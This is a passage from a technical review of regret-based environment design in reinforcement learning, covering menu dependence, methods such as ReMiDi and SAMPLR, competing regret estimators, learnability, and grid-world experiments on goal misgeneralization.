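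4. Discard the episode if all of it could have occurred in an earlier round. Otherwise, use it to train the new policy and adversary.
5. When the new pair reaches equilibrium, store it and return to step 2, until every level has appeared in some adversary's mix.

The working version runs each round for a fixed number of steps instead of checking for equilibrium, and the maze experiments used four rounds. Each adversary uses robust prioritized level replay, which generates levels at random and keeps those with the highest regret. A single network is trained throughout and updated only on the parts of an episode that differ from earlier rounds. Because the rounds share this network, training in a later round can still disturb what it learned earlier.

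### What the experiments found

The simplest test had six levels and two actions, with rewards of plus or minus 0.1, 0.7 or 1. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret-based training reached zero regret on all six, as expected in the favourable case. Beukman and colleagues then paired the levels so that the two in each pair looked alike. The adversary soon chose only the pair with rewards of 1 and −1, and the agent did worse than it could have on the other two pairs. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

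Ordinary minimax regret is a loose rule in this test because of the rewards. On the pair of levels with the highest stakes, no policy can get its largest regret below 1. On one of the other pairs, action A earns 0.2 less than action B on one level and 1.4 more on the other. Choosing A seven times in eight keeps regret down to 0.175 on both levels. But a policy that chooses A only 29% of the time can still be optimal under minimax regret over all six levels, because its regret on this pair stays below 1.

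In a second test, the agent had to find the one correct lever among 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct, and it earned 1 for pulling that lever or −1 for pulling any other. On the rest it could not see the answer, and the rewards were ten times larger. A random guess on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average, so its regret is about 19.7. The worst possible regret on a visible level is only 2, so minimax regret puts no constraint on the agent there. Agents trained with either method guessed correctly about once in 64 tries on hidden levels. On visible levels, the agent trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while the one trained with the ordinary method acted more or less at random.

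The researchers also trained simulated robots on two kinds of level. In one, the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. In the other, it had to guess an action it had no way of knowing, and received a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. They then measured the return from walking without disturbances, averaged over 10 runs.

| Robot | Regret-maximising adversary | Return-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
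|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The maze results were less extreme. With T-mazes in the level space, the ordinary method trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on standard test mazes, where ReMiDi did better. In another version, the adversary could blank out the agent's observations. The ordinary method then trained almost entirely on levels without observations, but its agents still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's did. An agent that trains on few useful levels is not always helpless, since some of what it learns on other levels can carry over.

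These demonstrations use levels built to have high irreducible regret. Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because practical methods measure regret imperfectly. Their theorems also assume that each round reaches equilibrium, an assumption that Monette and colleagues criticise in earlier methods.

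### The repair in the cheese example

ReMiDi solves the problem in the example of the maze and the two forks. In the first round, the adversary chooses the forks and the mouse learns to toss a coin there. In the second, the adversary must choose from the remaining levels. The mouse can tell the maze from the forks at once, so it can change what it does in the maze. Going to the corner has a regret of 0.4 and going to the cheese has none, so the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

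ReMiDi does not fix the three-door example without the sign. The adversary plays both levels in the first round, so there is no second round, and unlocking C still moves the agent from A towards B. ReMiDi stops irreducible regret on some levels from allowing bad behaviour on others that the agent can tell apart from them, but it does not remove menu dependence among levels that look the same.

### When added levels share observations with old ones

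The case is harder when the mouse can tell the levels apart only after it has started to act. Suppose the maze and both forks begin in the same lobby, which has a north and a south corridor. On the fork levels, both corridors lead to the fork. On the maze level, the north corridor leads to the cheese, for a return of 0.4, and the south corridor leads to the corner, for a return of 0.

In the first round, the adversary plays only the forks, so the choice of corridor makes no difference to the mouse's regret. A mouse that goes south and then tosses a coin is in equilibrium with this adversary. But the mouse has already seen the view from the lobby in the first round, so it must keep going south in the second. On the maze level it ends up in the corner, and its regret stays at 0.4. Going north and tossing a coin at the fork would have been just as good on the forks and better on the maze level.

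The repair can therefore fail when added levels share early observations with old ones, and whether it does depends on an arbitrary choice in the first round. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that a later round may not reach the lowest possible regret on its levels, because the agent must keep its earlier behaviour after shared histories.

They suggest, as future work, a stricter rule that would break ties on the largest regret by comparing the second-largest regrets, then the third-largest, and so on, whether or not the agent can tell the levels apart. This would settle the lobby example, because regrets of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 beat regrets of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. But duplicating a level could change which policy the stricter rule picks, which can't happen under ordinary minimax regret. Suppose one policy has regrets of 5 and 3 on two levels and another has 3 and 5. They tie, but if the designer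 duplicates the first level, the first policy's regrets become 5, 5 and 3 and the second's become 5, 3 and 3, so the second policy wins.

No tie-breaking rule helps if an added level looks the same as the old one throughout the episode. Suppose the visible cheese in the original maze returns 0.4 and the corner returns 0. In an added maze, the visible cheese is fake and returns 0, while real cheese hidden in the corner returns 1. The mouse cannot tell the mazes apart, and the episode ends when it reaches either spot. If it goes to the visible cheese with probability $s$ and to the corner otherwise, its expected regret is $0.4(1-s)$ in the original maze and $s$ in the added one. The larger of these is smallest at $s = 2/7$, so an ideal minimax regret mouse goes to the corner 71% of the time, even if fake cheese is very rare in deployment. The adversary needs both mazes in the first round, so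 ReMiDi has nothing left to refine.

The missing information here is how common the fakes are. SAMPLR, a method from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), supplies it. The paper's example is a self-driving car that cannot see ice on the road in advance. An adversary that often chooses icy roads teaches the car to drive slowly in all weather. SAMPLR lets the adversary keep choosing the levels but changes what the agent learns from them. At each training step, it works out how likely each hidden condition would be in deployment, given what the agent has observed so far. It then draws a condition from those probabilities, simulates the result of the agent's action and trains the agent on that result.

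If 1% of the look-alike mazes have fake cheese, going to the visible cheese earns about 0.4 on average and going to the corner earns 0.01, so a mouse trained this way goes to the cheese. Menu dependence also disappears among levels that look the same, because the agent now maximises expected return under a fixed belief.

SAMPLR requires the deployment probabilities, or an estimate of them from samples, and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the adversary plays every level that can occur in deployment. When the level space includes the two forks, the adversary may stop playing the maze, and SAMPLR cannot correct what the mouse does on a level the mouse never meets in training.

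## How estimates of regret bring in their own menu

The adversaries described so far know the benchmark return on every level. Real ones rarely do, because finding the benchmark on a level means finding the best policy for it. Training uses an estimate instead. If $\hat b(t)$ is the estimated benchmark on level $t$ and $\hat U(p,t)$ is the estimated return of the agent's policy there, the adversary looks for the levels with the largest

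$$\hat b(t) - \hat U(p,t).$$

In practice, the menu is the set of policies that produce $\hat b(t)$. This set may contain only a few of the policies the agent could learn, or include some it could not learn, and it can change during training.

An error in the benchmark matters only if it differs between levels. If the estimated benchmarks for levels 1 and 2 are $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$, an agent that mixes doors A and B goes through A with probability $(3 + \hat b_1 - \hat b_2)/9$. The same formula holds for exact benchmarks. If both estimates are 2 too low, the errors cancel. If only the estimate for level 2 is 2 too low, the probability of A rises by $2/9$, the same effect as leaving door C off the menu.

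### The antagonist's return

In PAIRED, the benchmark comes from a second agent, the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues let both agents play each level several times and compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average:

$$\max_i U(\tau^A_i, t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(\tau^P_m, t),$$

where $\tau^A_i$ and $\tau^P_m$ are single attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist.

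Suppose all three doors are open to both agents, and the antagonist adapts to each level the generator builds. If the antagonist never discovers door C, its best return on level 2 is 8, and a protagonist that has to commit to one door chooses A. If the antagonist does discover C, the benchmark rises to 10 and the protagonist chooses B. The levels, the protagonist's options and its returns are the same in both runs. Whether the antagonist discovers C could depend on its random seed, its network size or how much it explores.

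The antagonist needs to adapt to each level, but the room looks the same on both, so a single antagonist policy cannot take A on level 1 and C on level 2. The generator and the antagonist therefore have to choose the level and the door together, which is why the minimax regret theorem for PAIRED assumes that they respond to the protagonist as one player. Without that assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only a weak guarantee, that a protagonist in equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. For example, if the generator always plays level 2 and both agents always take C, no player can gain by changing its own choice, yet C has a largest regret of 10. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to web pages, likewise notes that if the antagonist and the generator fail to coordinate, training minimises regret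 only relative to the antagonist's policy.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in a car-racing game. PAIRED's generator often built simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, so the protagonist could learn little about difficult driving.

Using the antagonist's best attempt reduces noise, but it can overstate the benchmark on levels that involve luck. Suppose a level returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Every policy on the menu averages 5, so every policy has zero regret. But with four attempts each, the antagonist's best return averages about 9.4, which is more than any policy on the menu can earn on average. The protagonist's average return is 5, so the estimated regret is about 4.4.

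### The highest return seen

Prioritized level replay, which stores high-regret levels and trains on them again, can do without an antagonist. One of the estimates that Jiang and colleagues proposed for it, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the benchmark from the agent's own history:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level. A value network trained alongside the agent predicts the return $V(s_t)$ from the situation at step $t$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the current policy's measured average return on the level instead of a prediction.

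The menu is now everything the agent has tried on that level. If the agent goes through door C once while exploring level 2, the benchmark there rises from 8 to 10 and stays at 10 even if the agent never takes C again. In the variant with measured returns, this can make the agent switch from A to B partway through a run, although nobody has changed its network, its actions or the levels.

The estimate is least reliable on levels where the agent almost always fails. If the agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, its first ten attempts have a 90% chance of all failing. The highest return seen is then 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, even though the true regret is close to its maximum.

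### Positive value loss

The other estimate in Jiang and colleagues' paper, positive value loss, does not store a benchmark at all. It uses the value network's errors. At each step, the error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when things go better than the network predicted. The score adds up the later errors with decreasing weights, keeps only positive totals and averages them over the episode:

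$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, not a mix of levels. The formula uses only the agent's current policy, so the benchmark amounts to the agent's own better-than-expected attempts. Jiang and colleagues call the estimate highly biased for this reason. *PACE* (2026) adds that errors in the value network and the choice of $\lambda$ can distort which levels look valuable. Using actual returns instead removes that bias but adds noise and takes more computation.

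Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, try to repair positive value loss by adding a second term. They split the regret of an action into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value, and argue that positive value loss captures only the first. The gap in future value also depends on how well a model of the environment predicts what happens next. Their estimate is therefore

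$$\text{positive value loss} + \alpha \times \text{average prediction error},$$

where a separate network predicts the next observation and $\alpha$ sets the weight of its error. They combine this with a bonus for levels after which the agent's estimated regret falls on other levels. After 10,000 updates on small mazes, their agents had a mean success rate 22% higher than agents trained with ACCEL, a strong earlier method, for 6% more computing time.

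The added term has no benchmark, so merely adding an option to the menu cannot change it. But the term may not track regret. Cho and colleagues prove that the prediction error is an upper bound on one part of the regret, so a level full of unpredictable but harmless events can have a high score and no regret.

### Maximised negative advantage

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues object that positive value loss looks for the wrong surprises, since hard levels usually go worse than expected. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, starts from a single attempt with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$ and situations $s_0, s_1, \dots$. If the level is deterministic and $V$ is accurate, the benchmark on the level is at least

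$$\max_{0 \le n \le T}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\Big).$$

Each entry in this maximum is the return of a policy on the menu, which repeats the first $n$ actions of the attempt and then plays as the agent normally does. The maximum minus $V(s_0)$, the agent's expected return from the start, is a lower bound on the agent's regret.

Suppose a mouse expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. It wanders to a junction from which it expects 0.6, then takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, a policy that walked to the junction and then acted as usual would earn 0.6 on average, so the mouse's regret is at least 0.3.

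In practice, the value network may predict too high a return, and the bound then fails. Mead and colleagues therefore apply the idea to shorter stretches. For the $n$ steps after step $t$, they take the best value the agent could have had at any point in the stretch and subtract the value it ended up with:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le m\le n}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m})\Big) - \Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\Big).$$

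They combine the stretches with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$ and average over the episode. The score is zero if the agent has never solved the level.

Mead and colleagues tested maximised negative advantage on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Mazes with a blocked route are rare among random ones but the hardest to learn. Prioritized level replay did extremely badly with either of the two older estimates, but with maximised negative advantage it did better than every other method they compared except their new level generator, which uses the same estimate.

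### An exact solver, and a comparison

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an idealised estimator, which computes the best possible return in a small maze with a graph algorithm:

$$\max_q U(q,t) - \hat U(p,t).$$

A new action or a change in the level can change this benchmark, but the agent's luck and experience cannot. The solver's menu may also be larger than the agent's policy class, since it can include routes the network is too small to learn. If C were such a route, the solver would make the agent switch from A to B, just as an antagonist with access to C would.

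The three-door example shows how much the estimates can differ. Suppose all the doors are open, the two levels are equally common and the agent always goes through door A. Because the room looks the same on both levels, the value network predicts the average return, 7, for both.

| Estimate of A's regret | Level 1 | Level 2, C not yet tried | Level 2, C tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0 | 6 | 6 |
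| Antagonist's return, or highest return seen, minus A's measured return | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Highest return seen minus predicted return | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Positive value loss | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The last row leaves out a constant weight and treats both levels as solved.)

A falls short only on level 2, but positive value loss selects level 1, where A earns 3 more than the network predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo also ranks level 1 higher until the agent has tried C. Maximised negative advantage selects level 2, but for a different reason than regret does. It scores each level by how far the agent's return falls below the predicted 7, so it selects the level where the agent earns least, as a return-minimising adversary would. The decision rule corresponding to that adversary, maximin return, selects B whether or not C is available.

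If the agent could see the level number, the network would learn to predict 10 and 4. Maximum Monte Carlo would then match the second row. Positive value loss and maximised negative advantage would be zero on both levels, because the network's predictions would have no error, even though the agent would still earn 6 less on level 2 than it could.

### Keys and Chests

In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the benchmark but kept the same level space. In Keys and Chests, a mouse collects keys in a maze and spends them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it cannot use.

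They trained agents with ACCEL, which stores high-regret levels and makes small random edits to them. The edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When regret was measured against the highest return observed, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization, which uses no benchmark. When the exact solver provided the benchmark, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

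Their explanation is that the highest return seen is too low on distinguishing levels in particular, because chests are rare there and the mouse is unlikely to earn a high return by chance. As a made-up example, suppose each chest is worth 1 and the mouse could open three on either kind of level. On an ordinary level it opens two on average and has once opened three, so its estimated regret is 1, which is correct. On a distinguishing level it opens 0.5 on average and has never opened more than one, so its estimated regret is 0.5, although its true regret is 2.5. The adversary therefore prefers the ordinary level, whereas an adversary with a solver would choose the distinguishing level.

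In the experiment, adversaries in the other settings played distinguishing levels more often than they occurred at random, but the adversary with the weaker benchmark did not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility let the biased estimates mislead the adversary more than prioritized level replay did.

This is good evidence that the benchmark can determine what an agent learns, but it is not evidence of menu dependence. The solver adds the efficient way of opening chests to the menu, and the agent ends up adopting it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives allows a switch to a newly added option.

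The two benchmarks also differ in accuracy. The highest return seen is wrong by different amounts on different levels and changes as the agent practises, so the agents had different training histories as well as different menus. The mouse also sees the whole maze, so an ideal agent with enough capacity would have zero regret on every level, and adding options could not reorder the old ones. A cleaner test would use two exact solvers on levels that look the same, include door C in only one solver's calculation, and check whether including C changes how often an agent takes A, even if it never takes C.

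### Learnability

One way to avoid the problem is to score levels without a benchmark. For a level with success rate $p$, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds, learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

Learnability, $p(1-p)$, is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. The factor $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much the agent could still improve. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and some policy always succeeds, regret is $1-p$, so learnability is regret multiplied by the success rate. The score depends only on the agent's own success rate, so adding door C or a stronger antagonist changes it only if the agent's behaviour changes.

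Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argued for this score in *No Regrets* by examining the estimates then in use. They collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspected that the value network caused these problems, because it has trouble predicting returns when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

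Their own method regularly tries the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It outperformed domain randomization and the regret-based methods in all four test domains. Only an idealised version of regret matched learnability, in the single-robot task. This version used $1-p$ as the score and drew only levels that a program had confirmed were solvable. Without the solvability check it did poorly, because impossible levels have the highest score. In a task with only success and failure, a level's benchmark depends only on whether the level is solvable, so these results indicate that the fault lies in the estimates of regret rather than regret itself.

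Learnability has had mixed results in later work. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write new levels as programs for Craftax, a survival game. Learnability determines which earlier levels the model builds on and which ones the agent replays. Their agents earned a mean return 17% higher than the strongest alternative and won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods always lost. But choosing levels by learnability worked poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys and locked doors. They suggest that the final outcome of an attempt may carry too little information when a task has several stages. Learnability also requires many attempts per level to estimate success rates, and it applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues propose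 using the variance of returns instead.

An adversary that maximises learnability instead of regret is not playing a zero-sum game against the agent, so the agent's largest regret is no longer guaranteed to be small. Losing this guarantee is most serious for goal misgeneralization. If a mouse walks to the corner and finds cheese placed elsewhere only once in a hundred attempts, the levels with cheese elsewhere have a learnability of about 0.01. A maze that it solves half the time scores about 25 times as much. If the mouse never finds cheese placed elsewhere, those levels score zero, and the adversary has no reason to play them. The highest return seen and maximised negative advantage have the same problem.

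Learnability does not prevent stagnation either. At a fork where the mouse cannot know which way is correct, it succeeds half the time no matter how long it trains, so the fork keeps the highest possible learnability score.

### Hints as a benchmark

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, brought regret to the training of language models. A single model plays two roles. As designer, it writes a training environment as a Python program, along with a hint of a few sentences. As agent, it attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret of environment $e$ with hint $h$ is

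$$\bar r(e \mid h) - \bar r(e),$$

the average return with the hint minus the average return without it. The hinted agent takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The menu consists of whatever the model can do once it has read the hint, so the benchmark depends on how much the hint gives away. The instructions ask for the key insight and forbid revealing the exact answer, but that leaves a wide range. In one environment, the hint described the right pattern of measurements almost completely, and the average return rose from 0 to 1. In another, it only narrowed the search, and the return rose from 0.30 to 0.65. The difference between those two gaps partly reflects the hints rather than how far the unaided agent falls short.

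The designer's reward also gives a weight of only 0.4 to the regret estimate, with negative values set to zero. The other 0.6 goes to a bonus for environments that the agent solves between 40% and 60% of the time. The bonus declines outside that range. Like learnability, it favours middling success rates and needs no benchmark.

The largest model Liu and colleagues trained, with 30 billion parameters, raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The best average from training on a fixed set of environments was 53.0. In a separate run on tool use, the average over three tests rose from 53.3 to 61.1. When the designer was instead rewarded for how far the agent's results departed from their recent average, the score on the eight tests was 55.9. This change replaced both the regret estimate and the difficulty bonus, so it doesn't show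 how much regret contributed.

The estimated regret for the two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, was negative for long stretches of training. True regret cannot be negative, so in those stretches the hinted agent was not a valid benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to hints that misled the agent. Both models still improved, by 5.2 and 5.7 points.

Liu and colleagues also prove that in any equilibrium without randomisation, the agent does as well as possible without hints on every valid environment. The proof treats regret as the designer's whole reward and makes two strong assumptions about hints. The first is that a hint always raises the agent's return to exactly the best that any policy could achieve without it, which removes the estimation problem. The second is that a single policy can learn to match the hinted returns on all environments at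 once. Some policy then has zero regret everywhere, so menu dependence cannot arise. The second assumption fails if hints reveal something the agent cannot observe. In the three-door room, a hint to take C on level 2 would show a regret of 6 for an agent that goes through A. The agent could eliminate that regret only by always taking C, and it would then lose 10 on level 1.

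## Testing whether a trained policy depends on its levels

Exact minimax regret depends on which levels exist, but not on how often a generator produces them. The closest evidence on whether trained agents behave this way comes from grid-world experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The researchers varied how often distinguishing levels appeared in training, from one in ten to one in 100,000, while keeping the set of possible levels the same.

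### The three grid worlds

All three worlds use the fully visible 13-by-13 maze, and each episode lasts at most 128 steps. Two generators produce the training levels. One makes distinguishing levels, and the other makes filler levels, where a mouse that pursues the proxy goal loses little or nothing.

In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in filler levels and on a random free square in distinguishing levels. Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. The cheese lies on the dish in filler levels and usually somewhere else in distinguishing ones. The agent's observation encodes the dish six times and the cheese only once, which makes following the dish easier to learn. In Keys and Chests, keys are scarce in filler levels and plentiful in distinguishing ones.

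The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. A low score could result from poor navigation rather than a wrong goal, so they made two further checks. Returns on filler levels stayed high, except for one baseline in Keys and Chests. On distinguishing levels, agents with low true returns did well at the proxy goal.

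### How level replay and ACCEL search for levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced the practice of storing levels and returning to those where the agent seems to have most left to learn. Jiang and colleagues turned it into a regret-based method, robust prioritized level replay. With the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, each round does one of two things:

1. Two times in three, the generator produces 256 new levels. The agent plays them without learning, and the algorithm estimates its regret on each.
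2. Otherwise, the agent trains on stored levels, mostly those with high regret, and the algorithm updates their estimates.

The store holds 4,096 levels, and new levels replace stored ones with lower estimated regret.

The agent doesn't learn from new levels because training on them would pull it away from minimax regret. Suppose a fraction $q$ of training uses random levels and the rest uses levels chosen by a regret-maximising adversary. Jiang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy's largest regret then exceeds the minimum by at most $2q$ times the range of possible returns. This limit is a tenth of the range at $q = 0.05$, but at $q = 0.5$ it is the whole range, so the bound is uninformative. If a method trains on random levels, their frequency can matter even at equilibrium.

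Level replay can only keep levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that random search becomes less effective as the level space grows. Its method, ACCEL, therefore also edits levels that the agent has just trained on and keeps the edited versions with high regret. ACCEL solved nearly all of the paper's test mazes, while level replay solved under 80%.

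ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, but this fails at the boundary between filler and distinguishing levels. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret on any filler maze, but its regret can jump as soon as the cheese moves. High regret can't guide the search towards the first distinguishing level, so an edit has to produce one by chance.

### What happened as distinguishing levels became rarer

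Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels in both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Lack of experience doesn't fully explain this. If each of the 256 parallel mazes is new in every round, the published settings give about 1.6 million mazes per run in Cheese in the Corner. At a share of 1%, the mouse would have met about 16,000 distinguishing mazes and could still end up pursuing the corner.

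Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Each regret-based method combined level replay or ACCEL with one of two benchmarks, the highest return seen or an exact solver. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at even smaller shares. Most methods failed below some threshold. Level replay with the highest return seen was generally the least robust, and ACCEL with the exact solver succeeded at every positive share in all three worlds. The main exception to this pattern was that ACCEL with the weaker benchmark, the highest return seen, failed in Keys and Chests.

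In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed a level's type. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared four kinds of edit, each a sequence of 12 small changes.

| Kind of edit | Effect on the type of level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving | An edited level keeps its type | Better than the resetting edits |
| Resetting | The last change makes the level distinguishing only as often as the generator would | Worse than the preserving edits |
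| Mixed | About 35% of sequences preserve the type and the rest reset it | In between |
| Unrestricted | The last change places the cheese at random, or picks the numbers of keys and chests by coin toss | Succeeded even at a share of 0 |

### The levels an adversary can reach

Exact minimax regret would produce no such thresholds, because the level space is the same at every positive share. They must come from training that doesn't fully achieve minimax regret.

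Limited search seems to be the main reason. With the agent's learning method and the generator unchanged, changing the edits changed how rare distinguishing levels could be before training failed. The settings suggest that, at a share of 0.00001, level replay would draw about 31 distinguishing levels in a 200-million-step run and have no way to make more. ACCEL would draw about 16, but with preserving edits it can make varied copies of each. In the best case, copies of a single level could fill the store within a few dozen of the run's roughly 6,100 training rounds. With resetting edits, nearly every copy would turn back into a filler level.

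Filler levels are therefore harmless under the exact rule, but in practice each one uses up a draw that could have found a useful level. A level that the adversary never finds does not affect training. At a share of 0, the generator cannot produce a distinguishing level, but unrestricted edits can, and the agents learned to go to the cheese. Training thus depends on the set of levels the adversary can reach within its budget, which may be smaller or larger than the set its designers specified.

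*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) found similar effects when the algorithm designs both a maze and a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Its version of ACCEL normally made 7 to 10 edits at a time. Performance fell by about 40% with single edits and about 15% with three, although the generator stayed the same. Another version generated only one-room mazes with one object and a one-step task, and relied on edits for everything harder. It eventually performed about as well as the version that started from varied problems.

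Removing filler levels can hurt performance. In Keys and Chests, a share of 1 removes all levels with few keys and many chests, and agents trained without those levels did worse on them. This changes the level space itself, and minimax regret over the remaining levels does not bound regret on the removed ones.

Agents can also do better than minimax regret requires. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the distinguishing levels to those with the cheese in a square region around the corner. Minimax regret over these levels doesn't constrain what the mouse does when the cheese is further away. Some regret-trained agents still learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while agents trained with domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The successful agents must have generalised from cheese near the corner to cheese further away.

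Robustness also depends on how the observation encodes the maze. When the observation encoded the dish only once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The agent had the same information as before, so an ideal learner would have chosen the same policy, but the encoding changed which policy was easier for the network to learn.

### Other ways training can fall short

Even if the adversary can choose every useful level, training may not reach an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues proved that one variant converges. It uses a fixed list of levels, and the adversary shifts probability towards those with higher regret. The adversary learns much faster than the agent, every level keeps a minimum probability, and the adversary gets a bonus for spreading probability across levels. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

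Their practical version gives up some of these conditions, for example by replacing low-scoring levels with new ones. In a maze task where they could calculate regret exactly, it still did much better than the alternatives on the hardest solvable mazes. In the survival game Craftax, a fixed list of levels worked better than a changing one. Monette and colleagues suggest that searching for new levels may be unnecessary where good levels are common.

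The bonus for spreading brings back a dependence on duplicates. Let $r_i$ be the agent's regret on level $i$ and $\tau$ the weight of the bonus, which Monette and colleagues measure by entropy. Ignoring the minimum probabilities, an adversary that responds optimally gives level $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, and its total payoff is

$$\tau \log \sum_i e^{r_i/\tau}.$$

If the list contains $m$ copies of a level, that level's term becomes $m\,e^{r_i/\tau} = e^{(r_i + \tau\log m)/\tau}$, which has the same effect as adding $\tau \log m$ to its regret.

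In the room with only doors A and B open, regret is $5-5p$ on level 1 and $4p$ on level 2, where $p$ is the probability of taking A. The agent's best response is to balance the two levels so that the adversary plays them with total probabilities $4/9$ and $5/9$. With $m$ copies of level 2, this gives

$$p = \frac{5}{9} + \frac{\tau(\log 1.25 - \log m)}{9}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, ten copies lower $p$ from 0.58 to 0.32. Under the exact rule, unlocking door C has almost the same effect, so someone who didn't know about the bonus could mistake the effect of duplicates for menu dependence. With $\tau = 0.1$, the ten copies lower $p$ only from 0.56 to 0.53.

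The learner can also deteriorate. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics tasks with level replay. On the largest tasks, the agents' parameters grew, their value predictions became less reliable and progress stalled. Level replay kept prioritizing levels that the agents rarely solved. Limiting the size of the parameters and changing how the network predicted values raised solve rates without any change to the rule for choosing levels, even though the stall looked like regret stagnation. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown that parameter growth caused the decline, but their results show that a policy can differ from the ideal one for reasons unrelated to the adversary.

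### A controlled test

These causes are easier to separate in a small environment with a known solution, such as the room with doors A and B, where the ideal policy is a specific probability of taking A. The table gives this probability under ideal training with three kinds of level selection. Domain randomization samples all levels equally often, and each row makes one change to the original room.

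| Change | Regret-maximising adversary | Return-minimising adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Add a second copy of level 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Add a level where every door returns 0 | 0.56 | Anything | 1 |
| Add two forks that look alike | 0.40 to 0.75 | Anything | 1 |
| Unlock door C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Count door C in the benchmark only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

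(On one fork, going left returns 6 and going right returns 0, and on the other the returns are reversed. The agent can tell the forks from the room but not from each other.)

The other two columns are controls. For instance, if adding a second copy of level 2 doesn't switch the policy trained with domain randomization from A to B, the training or the measurement is too insensitive to reveal much about the regret-maximising adversary.

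The tester should measure every agent on the same held-out set, made up entirely of versions of levels 1 and 2 that differ from the training versions only in irrelevant details. The main result is how often the agent takes each door. The tester can also report regret, but must calculate it against the same benchmark throughout. Otherwise, counting door C would raise an agent's regret on level 2 even if its behaviour stayed the same. Adversarial training can circle around an equilibrium without settling, so averaging the results over several saved versions of each agent from late in training is safer than using only the last one.

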